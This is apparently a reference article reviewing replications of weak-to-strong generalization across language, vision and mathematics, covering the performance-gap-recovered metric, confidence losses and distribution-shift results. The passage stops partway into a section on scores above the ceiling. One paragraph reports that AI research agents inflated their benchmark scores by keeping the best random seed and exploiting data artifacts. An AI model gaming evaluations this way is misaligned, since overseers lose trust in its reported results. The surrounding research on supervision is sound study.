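# Replications of weak-to-strong generalization in vision, reasoning and larger model comparisons

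## The original experiment and how its results are measured

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained on labels from a less capable model often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them, even though some of the labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which reported it for language tasks, chess puzzles and the prediction of human preferences. Other groups have since repeated the experiment on images, on mathematics and code, and with openly available language models, mostly to learn whether the effect also occurs on other tasks or when the gap in ability between the two models is wider. The answer depends partly on how they measure the improvement, because the usual measure can fall while the improvement grows.

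### Weak models in place of people

Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues consider a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so their ratings would contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls such raters "weak supervisors".

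Testing this directly would require a superhuman model and correct answers that no human could supply. The OpenAI team instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can check the outcome.

Training pushes the large model to reproduce its weak labels, and a model that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their errors. Weak-to-strong generalization could still succeed because a large model has usually acquired much of the relevant ability in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. The weak labels then only need to bring out that ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

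Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in the analogy that could make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than the large models of 2023 copied the errors of small ones. Those large models had also been trained on plenty of human text about the tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any human text and may be harder to elicit.

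### The procedure

For a given task the experiment runs as follows.

1. The experimenters split a labelled dataset in half. They fine-tune (that is, train further) a small pretrained model on the first half, using the ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the second half, which it has not seen. On the language tasks its labels are probabilities rather than plain yes-or-no answers.
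3. The experimenters fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half with the supervisor's labels. If they use all the labels and make no correction for errors, this is naive weak-to-strong training.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do with good labels.
5. They score all three models against the correct answers on a separate test set.

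The supervisor in this design was trained on good data but is weak because it is small. It makes the errors of a small language model, which may not resemble those of a tired or uninformed person. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest, so the team could try many pairings of weaker and stronger models.

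### Performance gap recovered

The capability gap is the strong ceiling minus the supervisor's score. Burns and colleagues report the share of this gap that the student closes, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the same model trained on ground truth. The absolute gain is the numerator of PGR, measured in points. Some invented scores show how PGR and absolute gain can diverge.

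| Invented case | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gap | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Wider gap | 60 | 72 | 90 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Two-point gap | 78 | 79 | 80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two-point gap, student one point lower | 78 | 78 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-point gap, student one point higher | 78 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 1 |

Between the first two cases, the student improves by two points, but PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.4 because the ceiling rises by ten. Studies should report both the student's gain over its weak supervisor and PGR, since the 12-point gain matters to someone who wants an accurate model, while the PGR of 0.4 matters to someone who worries that supervision is falling behind capability.

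The last three cases show a more practical problem, which is that a small gap makes PGR sensitive to chance. With a gap of two points, one point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance in the student's score alone can shift PGR by 0.6. With a 20-point gap, the same error shifts it by about 0.06.

PGR is hard to interpret when the supervisor scores close to the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) used one open model, Mistral-7B, to supervise another, Llama3-8B, on grade-school mathematics problems. The supervisor scored 11.6%, the ceiling was 12.6%, and the student scored 9.2%, which gave a PGR of −2.432. The negative sign means that the student did worse than its supervisor, but the size of the number owes as much to the one-point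 gap between supervisor and ceiling as to the student's 2.4-point loss. On a commonsense test, the same supervisor scored 89.4%, above the ceiling of 89.1%, and Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid there. One student in that comparison scored 90.0%, better than both, yet the formula would have given it a PGR of −2. When all the models score nearly perfectly, there is no gap to recover. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, set aside four datasets for that reason.

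PGR can exceed 1, because the ceiling is the score of a model trained on ground truth, and a student can beat it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues averaged results over 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The larger models scored 75.1% before fine-tuning. Compared with that score, their supervisors were 4.1 points higher, the students 7.4 and the ceiling models 11.2. On questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, though part of that may be ordinary variation between training runs. Counting what the supervisor could add, Goel and colleagues put the true limit at 14.1 points above the larger models' original score. On their averages, PGR is about 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

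The comparison with the supervisor also does not show whether the weak labels were worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio. This is the error of a strong model trained directly on the small amount of correctly labelled data, divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training would have been the better choice, regardless of the PGR.

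PGR remains the standard measure, and researchers now optimise for it directly. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods with a high PGR on a dataset of chat preferences (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Some agents inflated their scores, for instance by training with many random seeds and keeping the best run, or by exploiting patterns in the data unrelated to the supervisor. Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it disqualified entries that gamed the test. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

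### Two ways to widen the gap

An experimenter can widen the capability gap by choosing a weaker supervisor or a stronger student. The formula has the same denominator either way, but the two changes affect training differently. A weaker supervisor puts more errors into the labels without changing the student. A stronger student receives the same labels, but its better pretraining may help it disregard the errors, or its greater capacity may let it fit them more closely. One cannot tell in advance which effect will be larger.

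In an image experiment, Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) kept the student fixed and varied how much training the supervisor's final layer received. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports opposite effects of the size gap between supervisor and student. A student of 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. But a 3-billion supervisor with a 7-billion student also produced larger improvements than a 1.5-billion supervisor with a 3-billion student, which the paper attributes to the stronger student. Because the supervisor also differs between those two pairs, the comparison is weaker evidence about the student alone.

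Gaps of equal size can produce different gains. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when their errors overlapped less with their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of that reflects differences in accuracy, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after they controlled for the accuracy gap. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related point for simple linear students. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the supervisors' largest errors, because it then filters them out.

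### The results of 2023

With naive training, students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing Burns and colleagues tried. A small side test on ImageNet photographs also gave a positive PGR. PGR and how it changed with student size varied a great deal between the three main tasks.

The language tasks gave the best results. The team took 22 public datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and turned each into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. PGR stayed above 0.2 even when a very small model supervised a very large one. It rose with supervisor size and with student size, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. The median PGR was lower, about 0.25, for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

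In chess the trend was reversed, and PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. The models had to give the best first move in a puzzle. The supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, with 5,000 used for testing. PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students with very weak supervisors scored below the same model without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this loss because its baseline is the supervisor's performance.

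The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. This task is the closest to the problem that motivated the work, because RLHF depends on reward models, but it had the weakest results. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even for fairly small gaps between supervisor and student, and it did not clearly improve with larger students.

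Copying the supervisor's errors explains part of this. In reward modelling with large gaps between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that naive training on unlimited data should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports this, reporting that students larger than their teacher outperformed it only over a limited range of training data and eventually matched it. But copying cannot be the whole explanation, because larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did on all three tasks, including chess, where the larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

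A stronger student raised PGR on language tasks, lowered it in chess and made little difference in reward modelling, so later studies testing these results had no single trend to confirm.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce the copying. A loss is the quantity that training minimises, and their confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions:

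$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" for input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the distance between a prediction and its target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts.

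Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Naive training pulls the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the combined target is 0.65, and with $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. The team used 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, raising $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training. They set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which assumes they knew roughly how common each answer was.

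The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the size gap between the two models was widest. OpenAI describes the resulting GPT-4 student as typically performing somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive training, and when the two models were close in size, it often helped little or made results worse. A replication with a narrow gap could therefore find no benefit without contradicting the original.

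It did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. There, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. In chess, the team used bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. This improved PGR most for the largest chess students, but in early trials it produced only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

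## Tests on image classification

Burns and colleagues ran the first image test as a side test on ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The students were two DINO models, a ResNet50 and a stronger vision transformer (ViT-B/8), which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs. The team then used these labels to train a single linear layer on top of each DINO model, left the rest of the model unchanged, and tested the result on 10,000 other photographs.

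| Student | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

The stronger student gained almost twice as many points but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Its ceiling was 11.2 points higher than the other student's and its score 3.5 points higher, or about a third of a point of accuracy for each extra point of ceiling. The students also differed in training, with the ResNet50 layer trained for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 layer for five. DINO's pretraining, unlike that of the language models, contained no human answers to the task.

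Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated both pairings. PGR was higher than in the original test for both students, at 0.74 for ResNet50 and 0.61 for ViT-B/8, but the order was the same. For the ViT-B/8 run, they retrained AlexNet's last layer and searched for the student's best learning rate and training length. Their student scored 66.8%, although its supervisor, at 54.9%, was slightly weaker than the one in the original test. The two teams used the same pair of models and the same dataset, but their PGRs differ by 0.19. This is more than the difference between the two students in the original test, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

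### Weak labels with and without ground truth

*Vision Superalignment* (2024), by Guo, Chen and colleagues, came two months after the OpenAI paper and included a much larger set of image experiments. Its abstract reports that weak supervision can beat fine-tuning a strong model on the whole dataset, but in those runs the student was trained on the correct labels as well as the supervisor's predictions. On ImageNet, a vision transformer called ViT-B scored 83.53% after training on ground truth alone, and 83.86% when it also received the predictions of a weaker ResNet50. With only the ResNet50's predictions, it scored 82.51%, about one point below its score with ground truth alone.

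That gain of a third of a point depended on correct labels, which a weak supervisor is meant to replace. Adding weak predictions to correct labels can also do harm. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a ResNet50 student scored 80.43% with ground truth alone and 78.64% when ordinary distillation added the predictions of a much weaker MobileNet-V2. (Distillation trains one model to match another's output probabilities.)

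The CIFAR-100 runs with only weak labels are the real test. Guo and colleagues report accuracies for these runs, and the PGR values below are calculated from them. The last column shows ordinary distillation from weak labels, which amounts to naive training. The other results are for the team's own method, an adaptive version of the confidence loss.

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Capability gap | Absolute gain | PGR | Naive PGR |
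|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.66 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 79.04 | 5.46 | 4.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 78.48 | 7.50 | 6.08 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.93 | 8.41 | 6.08 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | 66.85 | 74.67 | 13.58 | 7.82 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

(For the second pair the paper prints a gain of 4.37 points. The accuracies give 4.60, and 4.37 is the gain of the original confidence loss in the same column.)

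As the gap widens from 4.8 to 13.6 points, PGR falls from 0.89 to 0.58 and the absolute gain rises from 4.3 to 7.8 points. The AlexNet test showed the same pattern, but with two pairs instead of five. The differences among the first three rows could be chance, since the test set has 10,000 images and a score near 77% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The fall to 0.58 is too large to be chance. Architecture also changes from row to row, so the size of the gap is not the only possible explanation. The two MobileNet-V2 rows do share a supervisor, and there each extra point of ceiling again added about a third of a point of accuracy. In the two ShuffleNet-V1 rows, each extra point added two thirds of a point.

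Two features of the design probably make the test easier than OpenAI's. The CIFAR-100 supervisors and students are fairly close in strength, and Guo and colleagues do not describe a separate set of images for the supervisor to label. If the supervisors labelled the images they had trained on, their labels were more accurate than their test scores suggest. The result is still surprising because these students started without pretraining, which means elicitation cannot explain their gains.

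The team also tested a pretrained student, the ViT-B mentioned above. With weak labels only, it gained 2.15 points over its ResNet50 supervisor on ImageNet, out of a gap of 3.17 points, for a PGR of 0.68. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, Guo and colleagues report 67.42% for a ResNet101 supervisor, 71.99% for the student and 75.28% for the ceiling. The gap and the gain are both more than twice as large as on ImageNet, but PGR is lower, at 0.58.

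### Changing only the supervisor

In most of those comparisons, the gap widens at least partly because the student is stronger. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) kept the student and its ceiling fixed and changed the supervisor. The student was CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, and the supervisors were ordinary image classifiers. The task was to recognise 345 kinds of object in clip art. The results below are for naive training of a linear layer on top of CLIP, with a ceiling of 74.27%. The gains and PGR values are again calculated from the printed accuracies.

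| Supervisor | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Capability gap | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 69.47 | 71.53 | 4.80 | 2.06 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-34 | 59.96 | 68.53 | 14.31 | 8.57 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-26 | 57.20 | 67.26 | 17.07 | 10.06 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 55.22 | 66.80 | 19.05 | 11.58 | 0.61 |
| CvT-13 | 51.33 | 65.89 | 22.94 | 14.56 | 0.63 |

PGR does not fall here as the gap widens. From the best supervisor to the worst, the supervisor's score drops by 18.1 points and the student's by only 5.6. The student therefore loses about 0.3 points for each point the supervisor loses, so the gain grows by about 0.7 points and the gap by a full point. This raises PGR if it starts below 0.7 and lowers it if it starts above. The two ResNet32×4 rows in the CIFAR-100 table fit this pattern, since the supervisor loses 2.0 points, the student loses 0.6, and PGR falls from 0.84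 to 0.81. The trend in PGR can therefore reverse between studies even when students respond to worse labels in the same way.

In Liu and Alahi's experiment, however, PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. CLIP may be unusually insensitive to supervisor quality because it has already learned a great deal about named objects in pretraining. Li and colleagues also propose a method that uses this knowledge directly. It represents each class by a vector, which starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose vector is most similar to the encoded image, and training on weak labels adjusts only the class vectors. With this method, students scored between 71.8% and 72.5%, whichever model supervised them, and PGR reached 0.90 with the weakest supervisor. Because these scores barely depend on the supervisor, they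 may come mostly from pretraining, so the important comparison is with CLIP's score before any training on weak labels.

The same study covers five other visual styles, where the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling was a poor predictor of PGR. With naive training, PGR was 0.53 for sketches, with a gap of 14.4 points, and 0.21 for infographics, with a gap of 19.1 points. For paintings it was 0.09, although the gap was only 4.3 points. For ordinary photographs the gap was 0.24 points, too small for PGR to be meaningful, and the student lost 1.4 points.

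The form of the labels mattered more. The student beat the supervisor in five of the six styles when it learned from the supervisor's full set of probabilities, but only on sketches when it learned from one-hot labels, which name a single class. The probabilities also show which other classes the supervisor rated as likely, and that seems to be much of what makes the weak labels useful here. All these figures call for caution because, as the paper describes the procedure, the final scoring set includes images that the student had used in training, though this may be a notation error.

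### The adaptive confidence loss

The original confidence loss gives the student's own prediction a weight that is the same for every example. Guo and colleagues wanted the weight to vary from image to image, so that a student could rely on its own answer when it was confident and on the supervisor's otherwise. Their loss is

$$L = (1-\beta(x))\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \beta(x)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

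where $\hat f(x)$ is the class that the student considers most likely. The weight on that class is

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big) + \exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))\big)}$$

and $\hat f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's most likely class.

As printed, this formula does the opposite of what the team describes. Let $p$ be the student's probability for its own top class, and $q$ its probability for the supervisor's top class. Cross-entropy against a single class is the negative logarithm of that class's probability, so the two exponentials are $1/p$ and $1/q$, and the weight simplifies to $\beta = q/(p+q)$. Since $p$ is never smaller than $q$, the weight is at most one half, which it reaches when the two models choose the same class. If the student gives its own class 0.4 and the supervisor's 0.35, the weight is 0.47.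 If the student is nearly certain, giving its own class 0.9 and the supervisor's 0.05, the weight drops to 0.05, and training follows the supervisor almost entirely.

A minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would give $p/(p+q)$ instead, which is 0.95 in the last case and matches the description, so the printed version may contain a sign error. The team reports that more and more images had a weight of exactly 0.5 as training went on, which fits either version because both give 0.5 when the models agree.

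The method added little to naive training, whichever version produced the results. In the CIFAR-100 runs with weak labels only, naively trained students scored 3.8 to 6.5 points higher than their supervisors. The adaptive loss added another 0.2 to 1.4 points and beat the original confidence loss by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Later tests by other groups do not show a consistent advantage for the adaptive loss. Jeon and colleagues ran its original implementation on ImageNet with AlexNet and ViT-B/8, where it scored 67.9%, compared with 66.8% for naive training and 68.3% for the original confidence loss. Li and colleagues tested six visual styles, and a linear layer trained with the adaptive loss averaged 60.7%, slightly below naive training at 61.1% but well above the original loss at 54.0%. On infographics, a student trained with the original loss reached 18.4% accuracy, while its supervisor had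 31.7%. The original loss works badly if the student's confident predictions are poor to begin with.

### Images unlike the supervisor's training data

In all the tests so far, the supervisor labeled the kind of images it had trained on. A human expert might have to judge unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. Jeon and colleagues simulated this with a distribution shift between the supervisor's training data and the student's. They trained AlexNet, the supervisor, on one set of images and had it label a second set that differed systematically. They then trained the student, ViT-B/8, on the second set and tested it on more images of the same kind.

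The tests used photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, tissue images from a new hospital, and satellite images from a later period. Naive training gained 3.0 points on the animal photographs and 0.9 on the tissue images, but lost 0.5 on the satellite images. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.02, compared with 0.61 for the same models on ordinary ImageNet. The gaps between supervisor and ceiling were large, at 51 points for the animal photographs, partly because the ceiling model learned from correct labels for the new locations and the supervisor had never seen any. But the absolute gains also fell sharply, so the large gaps alone don't explain the low PGR.

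Another experiment separates the effect of the gap's size from that of the kind of shift. The team applied 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness, and used the smaller DINO ResNet50 as the student. Averaged over two ways of preparing AlexNet, the supervisor, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19. AlexNet got fewer than 15% of its labels right on many of those 11, so the student's failure there is unsurprising. Two milder corruptions are more informative because their gaps were similar with the standard AlexNet, at 15.9 points for changed brightness and 15.3 for heavy JPEG compression, but PGR was 0.40 for brightness and only 0.10 for JPEG compression. AlexNet was five points more accurate on the brightness images, which may account for part of the difference.

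The pattern of the errors may explain more of it. In synthetic tests on language data, Burns and colleagues found that students recover well from random errors but copy errors that follow a pattern they can learn. A corruption that pushes many images towards the same wrong class would create this kind of pattern.

Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN, that combines several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on images that all the supervisors label alike. It then trains on all the images, using a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as labels, and training adjusts these weights along with the student. The most accurate supervisor usually ends up with the largest weight, even though the student's training uses no ground-truth labels. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three shifted datasets from 0.02 to 0.16, which still leaves most of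 the gap. A plain average of the supervisors' predictions reached 0.10, so much of the improvement comes from having more than one supervisor.

*Robust SuperAlignment*, a vision-language study from the same year, reports a related limit. Standard weak-to-strong training transfers knowledge about clean images but typically not adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small changes designed to fool the model.

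### The same shift in text

Jeon and colleagues also ran the shift experiment on language models, which had to rate Amazon reviews. In the shifted condition, the supervisor labelled reviews by people whose reviews were not in its training data. The table gives the results of naive training, averaged over three runs.

| Supervisor → student | Reviewers | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Absolute gain | PGR |
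|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 8B | Familiar | 69.74 | 70.23 | 71.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 1B → 8B | New | 68.17 | 68.60 | 72.15 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 0.5B → 7B | Familiar | 67.71 | 68.61 | 69.42 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 0.5B → 7B | New | 66.34 | 67.69 | 70.78 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 0.5B → 14B | New | 66.34 | 70.97 | 75.66 | 4.63 | 0.50 |

PGR drops by about 0.2 for both pairs the team tested in both conditions, so by that measure the shift reduces the effect here too. But the absolute gain hardly changes for Llama and rises for Qwen. Students in the shifted condition had more training examples, which probably helped them, and with familiar reviewers the gaps were under two points. The evidence that a shift reduces the effect is therefore much weaker for these reviews than for images.

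The last two rows differ only in the size of the student, and doubling it from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised both the gain and PGR. Larger students also raised both in OpenAI's language tests, but not in the AlexNet test. On medical exam questions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised students of 7 and 70 billion parameters. The gain rose from 0.3 points with the smaller student to 1.9 with the larger, but PGR stayed at about 0.18.

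In a third kind of test, weak models chose between pairs of chatbot replies, and the student learned to write replies like the chosen ones. GPT-4o judged how often the student's replies were more harmless after this training than before. Naive PGR was 0.23 when the weak models had learned from judgements of harmlessness and 0.22 when they had learned from judgements of helpfulness, although the students in the second case had three times as many training examples.

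## Tests on mathematics and code

In the image tests, the supervisor gave the student a label for each picture, or a probability for each possible label. In mathematics, the supervisor has to write out a solution, and the student learns to reproduce the whole text. This is a harder test for several reasons. A guess between two labels is right half the time, but a guess at the answer to an open-ended problem is almost always wrong. The student also learns any faulty steps in the solution, which can occur even when the final answer is correct. The confidence loss does not carry over directly either, because it needs a fixed set of labels, which written solutions do not have.

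### Naive training on written solutions

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, used the standard collections GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The student was Llama2-70b, which has 70 billion parameters, and the supervisors were Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. Following OpenAI's procedure, the student learned from its supervisor's solutions to half of the problems (7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH).

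Naive training achieved little. On GSM8K, the student supervised by Gemma-2b scored 29.04%, compared with 25.17% for Gemma-2b and 71.95% for the ceiling, so PGR was 0.08. (The paper shows its ceilings only in a chart, so this one and the MATH ceiling of 17.8% are calculated from its printed PGRs.) On MATH, Gemma-2b scored 11.6% and the student 10.0%, or 58 and 50 of the 500 test questions. The eight-question difference could be chance, so the result is better evidence that the student gained nothing than that training harmed it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a similar failure with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' output.

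The GSM8K scores suggest that the student copied its supervisor's level of skill. Gemma scored 34.3 points lower than Mistral, and Gemma's student scored 32.3 points lower than Mistral's. The student therefore scored about 0.9 points lower for each point lower its supervisor scored, compared with only about 0.3 points for CLIP in the image tests.

### Learning from agreement and disagreement

Yang and colleagues' own method has two stages, and neither uses ground truth for the student's half of the problems.

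1. The student solves each training problem after seeing four of the supervisor's solutions as examples. Where its final answer matches the supervisor's, the team keeps both solutions and fine-tunes the student on them. On GSM8K they ran this stage twice.
2. The fine-tuned student solves each problem ten times. If at least six of its solutions share an answer, the team treats that answer as correct. Further training then teaches the student to prefer a solution with that answer to a solution with a different one. One solution in each pair always comes from the supervisor.

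In one training problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor left out the doubling and answered 15, while the student's majority answer was 25. The method therefore marked the supervisor's solution as the rejected one in the pair and one of the student's as the preferred one. The majority answer was right here, but the method would have treated it as correct even if it had been wrong.

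Agreement was a good filter on easy problems. Of the GSM8K solutions by Gemma that were kept in the first round, 88% had the correct answer, although Gemma solved only a quarter of the test problems. On MATH, the two models agreed on only 448 of 6,000 problems. To have enough training data, the team added solutions on which the models disagreed to reach a total of 1,000, and only about 30% of these had the correct answer.

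The table gives results for naive training and the full method. Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of preference training in the second stage, ORPO and DPO. The table uses ORPO, which helped in all six cases. DPO lowered every MATH score by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

| Task and supervisor | Supervisor (%) | Naive student (%) | Two-stage student (%) | Capability gap | Naive PGR | Two-stage PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
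| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 63.91 | 46.8 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 68.16 | 38.1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 72.18 | 12.4 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 4.4 | 5.8 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 11.6 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 6.2 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 13.6 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

(The PGRs of the two-stage students and some of the MATH scores are calculated from the paper's other figures.)

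Naive PGR does not consistently rise or fall with the size of the gap on either task. With the two-stage method, GSM8K shows the same pattern as the image tests. As the supervisor gets weaker and the gap widens from 12 to 47 points, the absolute gain rises from 12.7 to 38.7 points while PGR falls from 1.02 to 0.83. The student loses only about 0.24 points with this method for each point its supervisor loses. The MATH values are too rough for this comparison because the gap with Mistral is 21 test questions.

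### How much the supervisor contributes

Llama2-70b reached a PGR of 0.83 with Gemma as its weak supervisor, but prompting alone produced much of that gain before any training. When asked to reason step by step, the untrained model solved 18.35% of the GSM8K problems. When its prompt also contained four of Gemma's solutions, which nobody had checked, it solved 56.48%. That is a PGR of 0.67, and it accounts for 38 of the 46 points between the untrained model and the two-stage student. A different choice of four examples raised the score to 64.06%, slightly above the two-stage result in the table, although Yang and colleagues point out that finding good examples is difficult without correct answers.

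The first stage allows a more direct comparison. The filter keeps pairs of solutions, one by the supervisor and one by the student, that reach the same final answer to the same problem. After one round with Gemma, a student trained on the supervisor's solutions from these pairs scored 42.91%, and a student trained on its own scored 59.21%. The steps in the two sets were about equally accurate, so errors do not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from solutions written in their own style.

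The first stage also used Gemma to filter the student's solutions, but this made little difference. Training on all the solutions gave 58.61%, only 0.6 points less than training on those that agreed with Gemma. Filtering with Mistral worked better and added 3.1 points.

The supervisor was more useful in the second stage. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, DPO training on preference pairs that included the supervisor's solutions raised the score from 62.62% to 66.19%, while pairs made only from the student's own solutions gave 62.40%. The student seems to have learned something from the supervisor's mistakes that it did not learn from its own, though this rests on a single comparison. Overall, the GSM8K results mostly reflect the elicitation of ability the student already had, and four rough examples were nearly enough for that.

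This problem was worse with the newer Llama3-70b. Prompting alone brought out most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH, and training helped little or did harm. Yang and colleagues therefore moved to OlympicArena, a much harder multidisciplinary collection, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the supervisor. The 6,020 training questions came without solutions, so they could not train a ceiling model or calculate PGR. The scores on the 313 test questions were as follows.

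| Model | Score (%) | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 11.82 | 37 |
| Student prompted with four weak examples | 8.63 | 27 |
| Student after naive training | 12.46 | 39 |
| Student after both stages | 15.65 | 49 |

Prompting cannot explain the improvement, since the prompted student did worse than its supervisor. But each score has a standard error of about six questions, so the two-question gain from naive training is not evidence of improvement, and the twelve-question gain from the full method is only suggestive.

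### Scores above the ceiling

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used the same training problems but did not train their own supervisors. Ready-made chat models, which already wrote clear step-by-step answers, supervised larger models from the same family that had only been pretrained.

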